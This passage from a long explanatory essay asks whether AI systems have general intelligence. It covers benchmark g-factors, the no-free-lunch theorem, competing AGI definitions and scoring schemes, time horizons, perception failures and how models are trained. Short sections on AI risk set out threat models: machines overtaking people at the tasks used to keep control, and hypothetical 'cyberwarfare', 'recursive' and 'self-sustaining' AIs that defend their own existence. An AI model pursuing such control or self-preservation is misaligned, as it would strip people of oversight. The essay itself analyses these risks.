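Language models show the same pattern more strongly than people do. When Ilić and Gignac analysed 591 models on 12 tests, one factor accounted for about 66 per cent of the variation. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75 per cent for 156 models on 10 benchmarks. The research group Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.68 even between benchmarks of different kinds.

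This is weaker evidence about machines than it seems. Developers design each model to beat the last, so later models do better at everything. Krakauer found that one factor accounted for 90 per cent of the variation among 19 models, but only 77 per cent once he controlled for their release dates. Models also learn from much the same text, and developers try to improve scores on benchmarks they know. Ilić and Gignac leave open whether their factor reflects intelligence or only achievement, which is close to Chollet's complaint that training data can make a system more skilled without making it more intelligent.

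A strong g doesn't mean high ability either. If three models score 10, 20 and 30 per cent on every test, a single factor explains all the differences between their scores, but all three do badly on every test.

### "No free lunch"

People who think mathematics rules out general intelligence usually cite the "no free lunch" theorem. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) gives an exact version. In this version, a problem is any rule that assigns one of k labels to each input in a finite set. A learning method sees the right labels for some inputs and guesses the rest. If every possible rule counts equally, every method gets the same average share of its guesses wrong, (k − 1)/k. With two labels, that share is one half, the same as from tossing a coin.

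The smallest example has two inputs and two labels. Suppose the sky is either blue or grey each day. A forecaster sees Monday's sky and predicts Tuesday's. There are four possible cases.

| Monday | Tuesday | Predict the same | Predict the opposite | Always predict blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | Blue | Right | Wrong | Right |
| Blue | Grey | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| Grey | Blue | Wrong | Right | Right |
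| Grey | Grey | Right | Wrong | Wrong |

Each method is right in two of the four cases, but the methods are equally accurate only if the cases are equally likely. If the weather tends to persist, so that the cases have probabilities of 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4 from top to bottom, predicting the same weather is right 80 per cent of the time, predicting the opposite 20 per cent, and always predicting blue 50 per cent.

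A learner needs some connection between what it has seen and what it has not, and unequal chances alone do not guarantee one. With chances of 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2, Monday is more often blue than grey, but Tuesday is equally likely to be either, whatever happened on Monday, and all three methods again score 50 per cent. Giving every rule equal weight removes all such connections. Lattimore and Hutter point out that even after a thousand years of blue skies, equal weighting would make a green sky as likely as a blue one tomorrow.

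An average over all possible problems is mostly an average over problems with no simple pattern to learn. For example, there are 2²⁰, or about a million, rules that assign one of two labels to each of 20 inputs. Fewer than 1,024 programs are shorter than 10 bits, so fewer than one rule in a thousand has a description that short. The problems people care about usually do have simple patterns. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) argues that they share a lot of structure, and that the built-in biases of neural networks suit that structure well.

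The theorem shows that every learner depends on assumptions. A forecaster who always predicts the opposite of today's weather would be right in a world where the weather alternated daily. Lattimore and Hutter's positive result is modest. It shows that some method beats chance when simple problems count for more, though perhaps not by much. So no learner can be best at everything, but one may be good at nearly everything people have reason to try.

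### LeCun, Hassabis and the limits of people

In December 2025, two of the best-known researchers in AI argued publicly about whether people have general intelligence. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports the exchange. LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that people are highly specialised and only think of themselves as general. He gave the example of chess, which he said people are terrible at compared with machines because they don't have the memory to search through many sequences of moves.

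Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence". He accepted that "no free lunch" forces any finite system to specialise to some degree. But he argued that the human brain is approximately a Turing machine, able to run any program, and so could in theory learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. He also thought LeCun had missed how remarkable it is that creatures that evolved to hunt and gather invented chess at all.

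Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including LeCun himself, argue for his side in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. They respond to two reasons for calling people general. The first is that an ordinary educated person can do many things, to which they answer that she cannot play chess like a grandmaster or compose like Beethoven. The second is that humanity can produce a specialist in anything. They answer that Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the best human player ever, is only good at chess by human standards, since it isn't hard to write a program that beats him. People are also far worse than bats at finding their way by echoes. In their view, we feel general because we cannot see our own blind spots.

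They deny that they have confused the two terms. Universal intelligence, in Legg and Hutter's sense, means acting well across all computable environments, while Hassabis seems to mean the ability to adapt to any computable task given enough resources. They say that people have neither. They doubt that brains are approximately Turing machines, and say that even if brains are, people have limited memory, time and attention, and can deal with only a tiny fraction of all possible functions.

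The Turing machine argument proves little about what is possible in practice. A person with pencil and paper could carry out a chess program's instructions. But if the program checks a million positions a second and she needs a minute for each, the program's work in one second would take her nearly two years.

But the tiny fraction, like "no free lunch", proves little because nearly all possible functions are noise. A mind that could solve every problem anyone will ever care about would still cover almost none of those functions. Hassabis's remark about hunting and gathering is much better evidence on whether human intelligence is general. Goldfeder and colleagues say that people adapt well within the range of tasks they evolved to address, but quantum mechanics and aircraft design are far outside that range, unless we stretch it to include anything people can learn. People have also made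 up for some of their blind spots by building sonar and chess programs.

### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues want researchers to aim for *Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* instead of AGI. A system has this kind of intelligence if it can adapt to outperform people at any task they can do, and to do useful tasks that people can't. They would measure it by how quickly a system learns new skills. This is close to Chollet's definition, as they acknowledge, but they object to the word "general" and to using people as the benchmark. They leave open who decides which tasks are useful.

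They expect specialised systems to win because resources are limited. A system that divides a fixed amount of energy among more tasks has less for each. Their main example is AlphaFold, which made dramatic gains in predicting the shapes of proteins by concentrating on that one task, and they say that the same AI should not also do jobs like folding laundry.

The argument about energy is strongest when tasks have nothing in common. When tasks overlap, work on one reduces the work needed for another, as when Beth used a single map for every route in town. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that training on several tasks can help when they share structure, but warn that it can also hurt performance when they compete for space in the network.

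Benchmark scores give no sign that the harm usually outweighs the benefit. If it did, models that were better at one thing should often be worse at others, but Krakauer found an average correlation of 0.71 between benchmarks even after he allowed for release dates. In a separate analysis that didn't allow for release dates, he removed the common factor from the original scores. Most of the correlations that remained were negative, averaging −0.24, and he interprets this as hidden specialisation. Most of that negative correlation is an arithmetic result of removing the factor. When five benchmarks have nearly equal loadings, the remainders add up to about zero, so they must correlate at roughly −0.25 on average. The scores don't refute Goldfeder and colleagues, however. Some developers spend more than others, which improves a model at everything, and these figures don't show what the same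 money would have achieved on a single task.

### Measuring generality separately from ability

Both sides of this dispute judge generality by how many tasks a system can do. Hernández-Orallo (2018), in *I.G.*, suggests looking instead at the difficulty of the tasks it fails. A system with limited resources cannot do everything, but it could do everything up to a certain difficulty. On this view, a system is general if it fails only hard tasks, and specialised if it solves some hard tasks but fails easy ones of another kind.

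Let ψ(h) be the share of tasks of difficulty h that an agent solves. Its *capability*, Ψ, is the area under this curve. To see how evenly the successes are spread, multiply ψ(h) by h before taking the area, and call the result M. Then

spread = √(2M − Ψ²) and generality = 1 / spread

Suppose agent A solves every task up to difficulty 5 and none beyond. Agent B solves half the tasks at every difficulty up to 10, perhaps all those about numbers and none about words. Agent C solves everything up to difficulty 2.

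| Agent | Ψ | M | Spread | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 12.5 | 0 | Infinite |
| B | 5 | 25 | 5 | 0.2 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 0 | Infinite |

A and B are equally capable, but only A is general. C is as general as A but much less capable. Unlike g, this measure applies to a single agent, so it doesn't depend on which other agents are tested.

In 2021, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues applied a more developed measure of generality to people, animals and machines. Among 496 people who solved mazes, the more capable were neither more nor less general than the others. In a test that involved continuing series of letters, two programs built around arithmetic progressions did very well overall but were less general than most people. They solved some difficult series but failed simple ones that followed another kind of pattern.

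The measure's weakness is that somebody has to define difficulty. Multiplying two ten-digit numbers is hard for a person and trivial for a calculator, while recognising a friend's face is the reverse. Many machines will therefore look specialised on a scale based on what is hard for people, as people will on one based on what is hard for machines. Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that any claim of generality is incomplete until it specifies the tasks, how often each comes up and the resources the system has. By that standard, people can be general over one set of tasks and specialised over another.

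### How much generality the risk argument needs

The argument that AI is dangerous is about the tasks people use to keep control of the world, such as research, engineering, persuasion, organisation and computer security. Ngo's premises require machines to overtake people at these tasks, not to be good at every computable problem. A machine that can't make sense of random functions is at no disadvantage against people, because they can't either. People fail every strict test of generality that Goldfeder and colleagues propose, yet they have more control over the world than any other species.

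So even if everything LeCun says about the word "general" is true, the danger is no smaller. A system with Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence could, by definition, learn to outperform people at all of these tasks. Goldfeder and colleagues themselves hold that AI need not be general to be powerful. LeCun also objects that being intelligent is different from wanting to dominate. That objection is about goals, and the orthogonality thesis supports it.

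Their case for specialists matters more to the argument about AI risk. A system that can model proteins but not people could not plan to take control of anything. If the best AI came as many narrow systems, and people decided how to combine them, none would have the breadth that the argument requires. But if developers let another AI do the combining, the whole might have that breadth even if none of its parts did.

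A machine would also need several of these abilities at once. One that excelled at breaking into computers but could not predict how the owners would react might soon be switched off. That gap would protect people only until the machine learned the missing ability, and Goldfeder and colleagues want developers to aim for fast learning.

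## Comparing AI systems with human abilities

Most definitions of AGI require a machine to match human intelligence, however broad or narrow that is, so they avoid the dispute over whether human intelligence is truly general. Anyone applying these definitions still has to decide which abilities count, which people to compare the machine with and how to combine the results, and different choices can lead to different verdicts on the same machine.

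### Ten abilities and one score

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines an AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as a well-educated adult's. Its list of abilities comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists developed from a century of factor analysis. The model has *g* at the top, broad abilities beneath it and dozens of narrow ones at the bottom, and most major IQ tests now follow it. Hendrycks and colleagues chose ten broad abilities, gave each 10 points and divided those points among smaller tests. A system that earned all 100 points would be an AGI.

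| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory: storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory: retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

(An earlier version of the paper gave GPT-5 a total of 58.)

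GPT-5 fell 43 points short of a full score, 10 of them because it could not store new memories. For example, it could not recall a grocery list it had been told the day before. It lost six more on retrieving what it had learned in training, including four for *hallucination*, stating invented things as facts. One sample question is how Napoleon won his South African campaign, and a good answer points out that he never fought there. GPT-5 lost 16 points on sights and sounds, including holding them in working memory. It lost the rest for slowness (seven), reasoning (three) and general knowledge (one).

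Hendrycks and colleagues admit that equal weights are only one possible choice. GPT-5 would have scored 60 per cent (54 of 90 points) if they had left out speed, and 52 per cent (57 of 110) if they had counted memory storage twice. They also leave out movement and touch because they want to measure the mind and not the body.

### What an average hides

An average lets any strength make up for any weakness. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of a system with full marks for nine abilities and none for the tenth, which would score 90 per cent. If the missing ability were memory storage, they write, the system would have a kind of amnesia that severely limited what it could do. They therefore advise publishing the score for each ability along with the average.

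The *geometric mean* is less forgiving. To calculate it, one multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root, so a single zero makes the result zero. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, uses a family of averages that includes both kinds. If s₁ to s₁₀ are the ten scores on a scale from 0 to 1, then

M(p) = ((s₁^p + … + s₁₀^p) / 10)^(1/p)

With p = 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. Lowering p gives the weakest abilities more influence. The formula approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0, and p = −1 gives the harmonic mean, which penalises weak abilities even more. Scores of 0.9 and 0.1, for example, have an ordinary average of 0.5, a geometric mean of 0.3 and a harmonic mean of 0.18. Fourati averages M(p) over every p from −1 to 1. GPT-4's score then drops from 27 to 7 per cent, and GPT-5's from 58 to 24.

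The 24 per cent figure is less exact than it looks. GPT-5 scores zero for memory storage, which would make M(p) zero whenever p is 0 or less, so Fourati replaces the zero with one millionth. This gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16 per cent. Using one thousandth instead, which seems just as reasonable, would roughly double that mean. Fourati also argues that 24 per cent agrees better with outside tests, since GPT-5 Pro scored about 18 per cent on ARC-AGI-2. But there is no reason to expect the two scales to match. ARC-AGI-2 doesn't test hearing or memory over days, and leading models now score over 90 per cent on it.

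How heavily the average should penalize a weak ability depends on whether another ability can stand in for it. Developers often make up for a model's lack of long-term memory by giving it huge amounts of text to read at once, and for hallucination by letting it search for facts. Hendrycks and colleagues call these substitutes "capability contortions" and think they create an illusion of generality, because rereading everything takes a lot of computation and breaks down when work lasts for weeks. But people also rely on notebooks and libraries, and we don't usually consider an engineer less capable for looking up a formula. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system with its built-in tools, because separating the model from the rest is becoming impractical and testing it alone tells us less about how the system will perform in use. They accept the awkward result that the same model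 can count as more or less intelligent depending on the software around it.

### Which people to compare with

Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind say that earlier tests lack a solid comparison with real people. Their framework from March 2026 lists ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning and self-restraint. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, draw on all eight. They leave speed off the list because it depends partly on hardware, but they would still measure it.

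The proposed procedure has three stages. Evaluators first give the system a broad set of tests for each faculty, keeping the tests private so that nobody can train the system on the answers. They then give the same tests, under the same conditions, to a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. Finally, they calculate the share of those people the system outperforms on each faculty. The result is a profile of ten percentiles, one for each faculty, instead of a single score.

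A system below the human median on any faculty would probably fail at some things that most people can do. A system above the median on all ten faculties should do well in many real situations. The paper profiles hypothetical systems because good tests for several faculties did not exist. That spring, Google offered $200,000 in prizes for tests of learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition, the faculties that Burnell and colleagues consider worst covered by existing tests.

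Few people would beat the median on all ten faculties. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would do so. But people who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others. If every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5 and scores followed a bell curve, one person in eleven would be above the median on all ten. A machine that met this standard would then be more evenly capable than about 90 per cent of the people it was compared with. Hendrycks and colleagues likewise say that a score of 100 per cent on their scale describes someone who has mastered everything on the list, which is more than a college degree guarantees.

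### The argument that AGI is already here

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a 2026 comment in *Nature*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues think that people demand more of machines than of each other. No person knows everything or can do every mental task, yet we consider people generally intelligent. We judge this by watching what they do, not by looking inside their heads, and we become more confident as the evidence grows. Chen and colleagues argue that by the same standard, current language models have general intelligence.

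They sort the evidence into three tiers, which Johnson describes in an article for their university:

- **Turing-test level:** basic literacy and adequate conversation.
- **Expert level:** gold medals at academic olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
- **Superhuman level:** revolutionary scientific discoveries.

The lowest tier takes its name from Alan Turing's 1950 proposal that a machine should try to pass as human in a typed conversation. In a March 2025 study, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73 per cent of the time, more often than they picked the actual humans, according to the opening of the comment, which Conffab's *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (2026) reprints. Chen and colleagues argued in February 2026 that leading models had reached the first two tiers. They didn't require the third, because hardly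 any people reach it.

Nine months later, AI helped produce a result that arguably belongs there. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. This conjecture from 1859 concerns the zeros of a function that helps mathematicians estimate how often prime numbers occur. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day with several checking programs. Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, had recently guessed that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050.

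Mathematicians are still working out which new ideas the proof contains. Because Alpöge and Claude worked together, the proof doesn't show exactly what Claude could have done alone. More importantly here, Williams suggests that this kind of ability may not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and programming, so a model that could solve the hardest problems in mathematics might still struggle to plan a wedding.

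Philosophers raised other objections in the comments on *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, an article on the philosophy news site Daily Nous. Tim Maudlin relied on Ned Block's imagined giant table of stored replies, which nobody would call intelligent however well it answered. Maudlin doesn't think it is biased to treat people and machines differently, because when a person gives a good answer, we already have relevant evidence that it came from a brain like ours. Similarly, a quick look is enough to recognise fruit in a shop until we learn that manufacturers have been making convincing imitations.

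Maudlin's point about the word "intelligence" is a good one, but it is weaker as a description of present systems, because nobody could have stored a proof of the Riemann hypothesis before anyone had found one.

Chen and colleagues describe AGI as a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. When critics reply that some of those tasks involve controlling a body, Chen and colleagues call the objection anthropocentric, meaning that it unfairly treats human traits as essential. Daniel Story noticed that their own definition is also based on what humans can do. Their argument is stronger when they point out that Stephen Hawking's physical limitations did not make him less intelligent, though Will Conner replied that Hawking still had a body and pursued goals of his own. Conner thinks a general intelligence has to form new goals in new situations. Chen and colleagues disagree,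 comparing language models to the Oracle of Delphi, which gave answers only when someone asked.

*Turing cycles* (2026) also criticizes the comment for treating "general intelligence" and "AGI" as the same. The two differ because a system can have a good deal of general intelligence without matching people at nearly everything.

This helps to explain how one group of experts could score GPT-5 at 57 per cent while another, four months later, announced that AGI had arrived. Chen and colleagues look for what a system does well, while Hendrycks and colleagues look for gaps. With people, both methods usually give the same answer. Anyone who can win a mathematics olympiad can almost certainly remember yesterday's conversation and count the cups on a table, so nobody needs to check. A machine's success at hard tasks is much weaker evidence that it can do these other things.

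### Time horizons

METR measures difficulty by time, so it does not need a list of abilities. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* explains that researchers record how long human experts take to finish each task, then estimate how a model's chance of success depends on that length. The model's *time horizon* is the task length at which it has a 50 per cent chance of success. Kinniment and colleagues reported in November 2026 that the leading horizon had been about an hour in March 2025, and that public models now reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks. They found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

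A model with a 27-hour horizon may still be too unreliable to trust with a day's work. Suppose its chance of finishing a task that takes a person t hours is 1/(1 + t/27). This gives 50 per cent at 27 hours. To succeed 80 per cent of the time, the model would have to be limited to tasks that take a person at most 6¾ hours, and for 99 per cent, at most about 16 minutes. The real curve may be steeper or flatter, but requiring a higher success rate always shortens the horizon.

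Test tasks also tend to be tidier than tasks at work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared METR-style estimates of time horizons at 80 per cent success with figures from inside two AI companies. The estimates were 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI found in its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam derived the estimates from other benchmark scores, which may explain part of the gap. Still, a gap this large is a good reason not to assume that a model with a 27-hour horizon can take over any 27-hour job.

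Progress also depends on the kind of work. Models usually match or beat METR's skilled testers at programming and optimisation, but they did worse than people when METR asked them to score philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America. A likely reason is that developers can train a model on millions of attempts at a program or a proof because a computer can check each one automatically, which it can't do for a philosophical argument. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warns that other kinds of work may not have sped up in the same way.

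### Easy questions that models get wrong

Long tasks show how much models have improved, but very simple ones are better at exposing gaps in their abilities. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) presents 544 questions that most people find easy. In one, the model sees a picture of coffee mugs and must count those in front that have no steam rising from them. In another, it must name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The questions come in 136 groups of four, and those within a group differ only in details such as names or layout.

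The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent of the questions correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues then estimated the share of groups in which a model would answer all four questions correctly four times each, which takes 16 correct answers in a row. The estimate averaged 86 per cent for the top five models and was 19 per cent for the weakest of the 18.

Some of that drop follows from simple arithmetic. GPT-6.2 Astra, the best model, is right 97.8 per cent of the time on a single try. If its errors were scattered at random, it would get 16 in a row right only about 70 per cent of the time, since 0.978¹⁶ ≈ 0.70. It actually succeeded with 92 per cent of groups, so it must get most questions right every time and a few wrong almost every time. Asking it again wouldn't help much with those few. Across all the models, about half the shortfall came from questions a model never got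 right and half from questions it got right only sometimes.

Human testers also made mistakes on these questions. They answered 91 per cent correctly on a single try, below the best models. The comparison is unfair in both directions. Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one earlier model had failed it at least once, which counts against the models. They also kept a group only if at least three of four people had solved its original question, which favours the people. They didn't ask anyone to get 16 answers right in a row, so we don't know how people would do by the stricter standard.

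About 73 per cent of the models' wrong answers came from misreading a picture, most often by misjudging a position or direction or miscounting objects. Another 8 per cent came from answering a more familiar question than the one asked. For instance, a model might give the textbook answer to a famous riddle even though the riddle's key condition had been changed.

*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) found a similar pattern in tasks that require intuitive judgments about images. Errors of perception caused 53 per cent of 8,573 failed attempts by 24 models, while errors of abstract reasoning caused only 5 per cent. In most of the rest, the model drew the wrong conclusion about something the image implied but did not show. When five or more models failed the same task, typically 80 per cent of them failed for the same reason. Kelly and colleagues also found that different companies' models tended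 to get the same question in a group wrong. If a developer uses one model to check another's work, both may therefore make the same mistakes.

Even vision consists of several abilities, and a model can be better at some than at others. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), GPT-6 Astra came first outright in 11 of 21 visual abilities but was behind Qwen 3.8 Max at perceiving colours.

### Moravec's paradox

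In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was fairly easy to make computers perform like adults at draughts or on intelligence tests, but very hard to give them a one-year-old's ability to see and move about. This is now called *Moravec's paradox*. He explained that our ancestors spent hundreds of millions of years getting better at seeing and moving, so these skills feel effortless to us even though they require an enormous amount of processing. Abstract reasoning evolved much more recently, and we find it difficult because we are not very good at it, though it may need far less computation.

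The results of Kelly and colleagues fit the part about vision. Their human testers did worst on questions about mathematics and procedures, with 76 per cent correct, and best on vision, with 84 per cent. The models averaged 98 per cent on mathematics and procedures, and 83 per cent on vision. The people answered a larger set of questions, so only the rankings are comparable. Across 19 narrower kinds of question, the correlation between the human and machine rankings was −0.64, so the kinds that were easier for people were usually harder for models. Of these, people did worst at logical deduction, which the models nearly always got right.

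Thinking for longer doesn't help much with vision, either. When Kelly and colleagues reduced how much Gemini 4 Carbon reasoned before answering, its reliability fell by 42 percentage points on mathematics and procedures but by only three on vision.

But the paradox describes a delay, which can be short. GPT-6 Astra, whose ARC results came out in September 2026, was reliable on 93 per cent of the mathematical and procedural groups and 74 per cent of the visual ones. GPT-6.2 Astra, which followed in November, reached 98 and 90 per cent, so the gap shrank from 19 points to eight. Evolution may also be only part of the explanation, since developers have concentrated on skills whose results a computer can check. The paradox's claim about movement needs separate tests with robots, because Hendrycks and colleagues leave out bodily skills and Kelly and colleagues grade only written answers.

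### Strange intelligence

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) think we should expect profiles like these. They call typical human intelligence "familiar" and that of AI "strange". An intelligence can be familiar because it behaves as ours does or because it works by the same processes. A dog's intelligence is more familiar to us than an octopus's, but even an octopus has to find food and a mate. AI has neither need, and its structure and history are different from an animal's. So it is likely to be superhuman at some tasks and worse than people at others, and to make startling mistakes even in fields where it otherwise excels.

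They argue that such minds cannot be ranked on a single scale from less to more intelligent. To give each mind an overall score, someone would have to divide all possible tasks into types and decide how much each type counts. One reasonable method might give a system 3.56, and an equally reasonable one might give a very different number. Fourati's rescoring of GPT-5, for example, more than halved the result without changing any of the test scores by more than a millionth.

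*g* already places people on a single line, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue persuasively that IQ tests predict other abilities only in humans, so a machine's high IQ score doesn't show that it has those abilities. They are less convincing when they follow Howard Gardner in suggesting that human abilities don't go together much either, because most of the evidence is against him. Language models that score well on one benchmark also tend to score well on others. A single line is therefore a fair summary for comparing people with people, or models with models, but it works badly for comparing a person with a model, because what is easy for one is often hard for the other.

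Chilson and Schwitzgebel's argument does not rule out superintelligence either. If one mind is better than another at every task, it comes out ahead however we weight the tasks. Bostrom's definition requires a machine to greatly exceed people in virtually all domains, and we could recognise that without measuring intelligence on a single scale. Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept that such a system is conceivable, but they expect people to keep some advantages for as long as AI is built differently from us.

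An engineer can alter a photograph so slightly that people don't notice, yet an image-recognition system will confidently mislabel it. Such images are called *adversarial examples*. Some critics concluded from them that these systems had never learned what the objects were, but later experiments suggested that the systems were responding consistently to real features of the images that people can't see. People also make perceptual mistakes, such as when they see optical illusions, and these aren't treated as proof that humans lack general intelligence. One absurd mistake or one brilliant result is therefore not enough to judge a system's general ability. The mistakes can still be dangerous, for example when a self-driving car misreads a sign, however capable the system is otherwise.

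### What it means to pass human level

There may be no single day when AI reaches human level, because a system can be much better at some things than at others. Suppose a system has two abilities that both double every year relative to a person's, one starting at half the human level and the other at a sixteenth. The first reaches human level after one year and the second after four, by which time the first is at eight times the human level.

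| Standard for "human level" | When the system reaches it |
|---|---|
| Its better ability matches a person's | After 1 year |
| The ordinary average does | After about 1.8 years |
| The geometric mean does | After 2.5 years |
| Both abilities do | After 4 years |

By the end of the fourth year, its better ability is eight times the human level. So anyone who doesn't take a machine seriously until it matches people at everything will by then face one that far exceeds them at some things. Chilson and Schwitzgebel credit the philosopher Susan Schneider with a similar warning, that people who expect AI to become just like us before it becomes superintelligent may be caught off guard.

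The uneven abilities of AI systems can also delay danger, because most plans require several abilities at once. This gives less protection when a plan doesn't need the abilities a system lacks, or when people or other software can supply them.

Hendrycks and colleagues therefore define several strategically important kinds of AI separately from AGI, and say that these could come before or after it. A "cyberwarfare AI" could plan and carry out complex attacks on power grids or financial systems. A "recursive AI" could do all the work of AI research and produce much more advanced systems without human help. Either could do this without being able to count objects correctly. A "self-sustaining AI" could run indefinitely, acquire resources and defend its own existence. It would probably need some substitute for the long-term memory that GPT-5 lacked.

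## How machines and people acquire their abilities

AI systems have an unfamiliar mix of strengths and weaknesses partly because they acquire their abilities differently from people. Evolution shapes the genes that build a human brain able to learn, and a person then gains knowledge through childhood and culture. A language model gets nearly all its knowledge and abilities from a single process, training, in which developers adjust its weights using first text and then tasks.

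### Genes, childhood and culture

Some animals in each generation leave more offspring than others, and their genes become slightly more common. The genes carry instructions for building a brain, which learns from what the animal sees and does. In most species, almost all of that learning disappears when the animal dies.

People pass on some of what they learn through speech, example and writing. The AI researcher Quintin Pope estimates the effect of this in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023). (A "sharp left turn" is a sudden leap in an AI's abilities after which it no longer behaves well.) If a brain changes only twice a second, it changes about 1.2 billion times in a 20-year generation, while evolution takes a single step. Even if only one ten-thousandth of what each generation learns reaches the next, culture accumulates information about 100,000 times as fast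 as genes do.

This arithmetic is very rough, since nobody knows how much information one change in a brain holds. But the conclusion could still hold even if the estimate is far off. People 100,000 years ago had much the same brains as we do but had no writing, farming or metal.

### One step of training

Pai (2025) explains in the university lecture *Training* that a language model starts training with random weights, so its first predictions are nonsense. A toy model with two weights is enough to show one adjustment of the weights in full.

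Suppose the model must choose between "Paris" and "Rome" after the words "The capital of France is". The input numbers 1 and 2 stand for those words, and the weights start at 0.5 and −0.5. The model's score for "Paris" is 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 2 = −0.5. A standard formula, 1/(1 + e^(−score)), turns this into a probability of 0.378. The error is −ln 0.378, or 0.973.

With this formula, the error changes with each weight at a rate of (0.378 − 1) times that weight's input, which gives −0.622 and −1.244. Both rates are negative, so raising either weight reduces the error. If the step size is 0.1, the computer makes these changes:

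- First weight: 0.5 + 0.062 = 0.562
- Second weight: −0.5 + 0.124 = −0.376

The probability of "Paris" is now 0.453, and the error has dropped to 0.792. The model would still answer "Rome", but one more step on the same example raises the probability of "Paris" to 0.521, and the model then gives that answer.

Nobody wrote a rule about France, and a programmer who looked at the weights would find two numbers with no obvious connection to geography. In a real model, each step changes billions of weights, and the same weights are also used for chemistry, French grammar and everything else in the text. Yudkowsky and Soares call such systems "grown, not crafted" in *Resources for Chapter 2*, another page accompanying their book. Engineers write the program that adjusts the weights, but they don't write the abilities that result.

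The example also shows why developers train a model on probabilities instead of counting its correct answers. After the first step the answer was still wrong, so a count would have shown no improvement and given the computer no direction to move in. Manning's *How does GPT Learn?*, a book chapter, explains that the measure of error has to be smooth, and that developers use a smooth substitute when what they want to measure is not. Developers therefore train the model on a stand-in for their actual aim even at this stage.

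### From predicting text to doing tasks

Predicting text is only the first stage of training, called *pre-training*. In the reinforcement learning that follows, the model attempts tasks, and training makes the steps in its high-scoring attempts more likely. For example, if it tries a mathematics problem eight times and gets the right answer twice, training reinforces the reasoning in those two attempts. Where no program can check an answer, it is rated by people or by a second network trained to imitate people's ratings.

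The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes thinks this kind of learning differs from human learning because it needs an outside judge. In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025), he imagines locking a group of mathematicians in a building for a month with pens and paper. They would come out knowing more mathematics, though nobody had given them new data or checked their work. People built modern mathematics this way before programs could check proofs. Byrnes credits their "discernment", a sense of whether ideas are plausible and fit together, which improves with practice. An AI can practise proofs with the proof checker Lean as the judge, but no program can judge military strategy or moral philosophy so reliably.

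When Byrnes wrote this in January 2025, AI had not proved any long-standing conjecture on its own. Williams reported in November 2026 that a mathematician working with Claude had since proved the Riemann hypothesis. The proof is in Lean, so it comes from the kind of field where Byrnes expected training to work well. Byrnes also accepted that language models had some discernment, since a chatbot asked whether an idea is plausible usually gives a decent answer. But he thought they lacked a way to keep what they had worked out and build on it.

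### How much language each learner needs

*Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) estimates that children hear between 2 and 7 million words a year, including speech they overhear. Current language models usually get trillions of words, according to *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026). The last column of the table shows how long a child would take to hear as many words as a model gets, at 7 million a year.

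| Learner | Words | Years of listening |
|---|---|---|
| Child up to age 12 | 24–84 million | Up to 12 |
| BERT, an early language model | Over 3 billion | Over 430 |
| A model trained on one trillion words | 1 trillion | About 143,000 |

The comparison exaggerates the difference in some ways. A child learns from sights and sounds as well as words, and parents point at things while they talk, whereas the model in this comparison has only text. The model also learns far more than how to speak. It picks up contract law, organic chemistry and several programming languages, a combination no child has learned by the age of 12.

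A better comparison would give a machine a child's amount of language and test only what a child learns from it. Researchers have tried this since 2023 in a yearly contest called BabyLM, in which teams train models on at most 10 million or 100 million words. The usual test of grammar shows the model two sentences that differ in one respect, such as "The keys are here" and "The keys is here". The model passes if it gives the correct one a higher probability, so random guessing would score 50 per cent.

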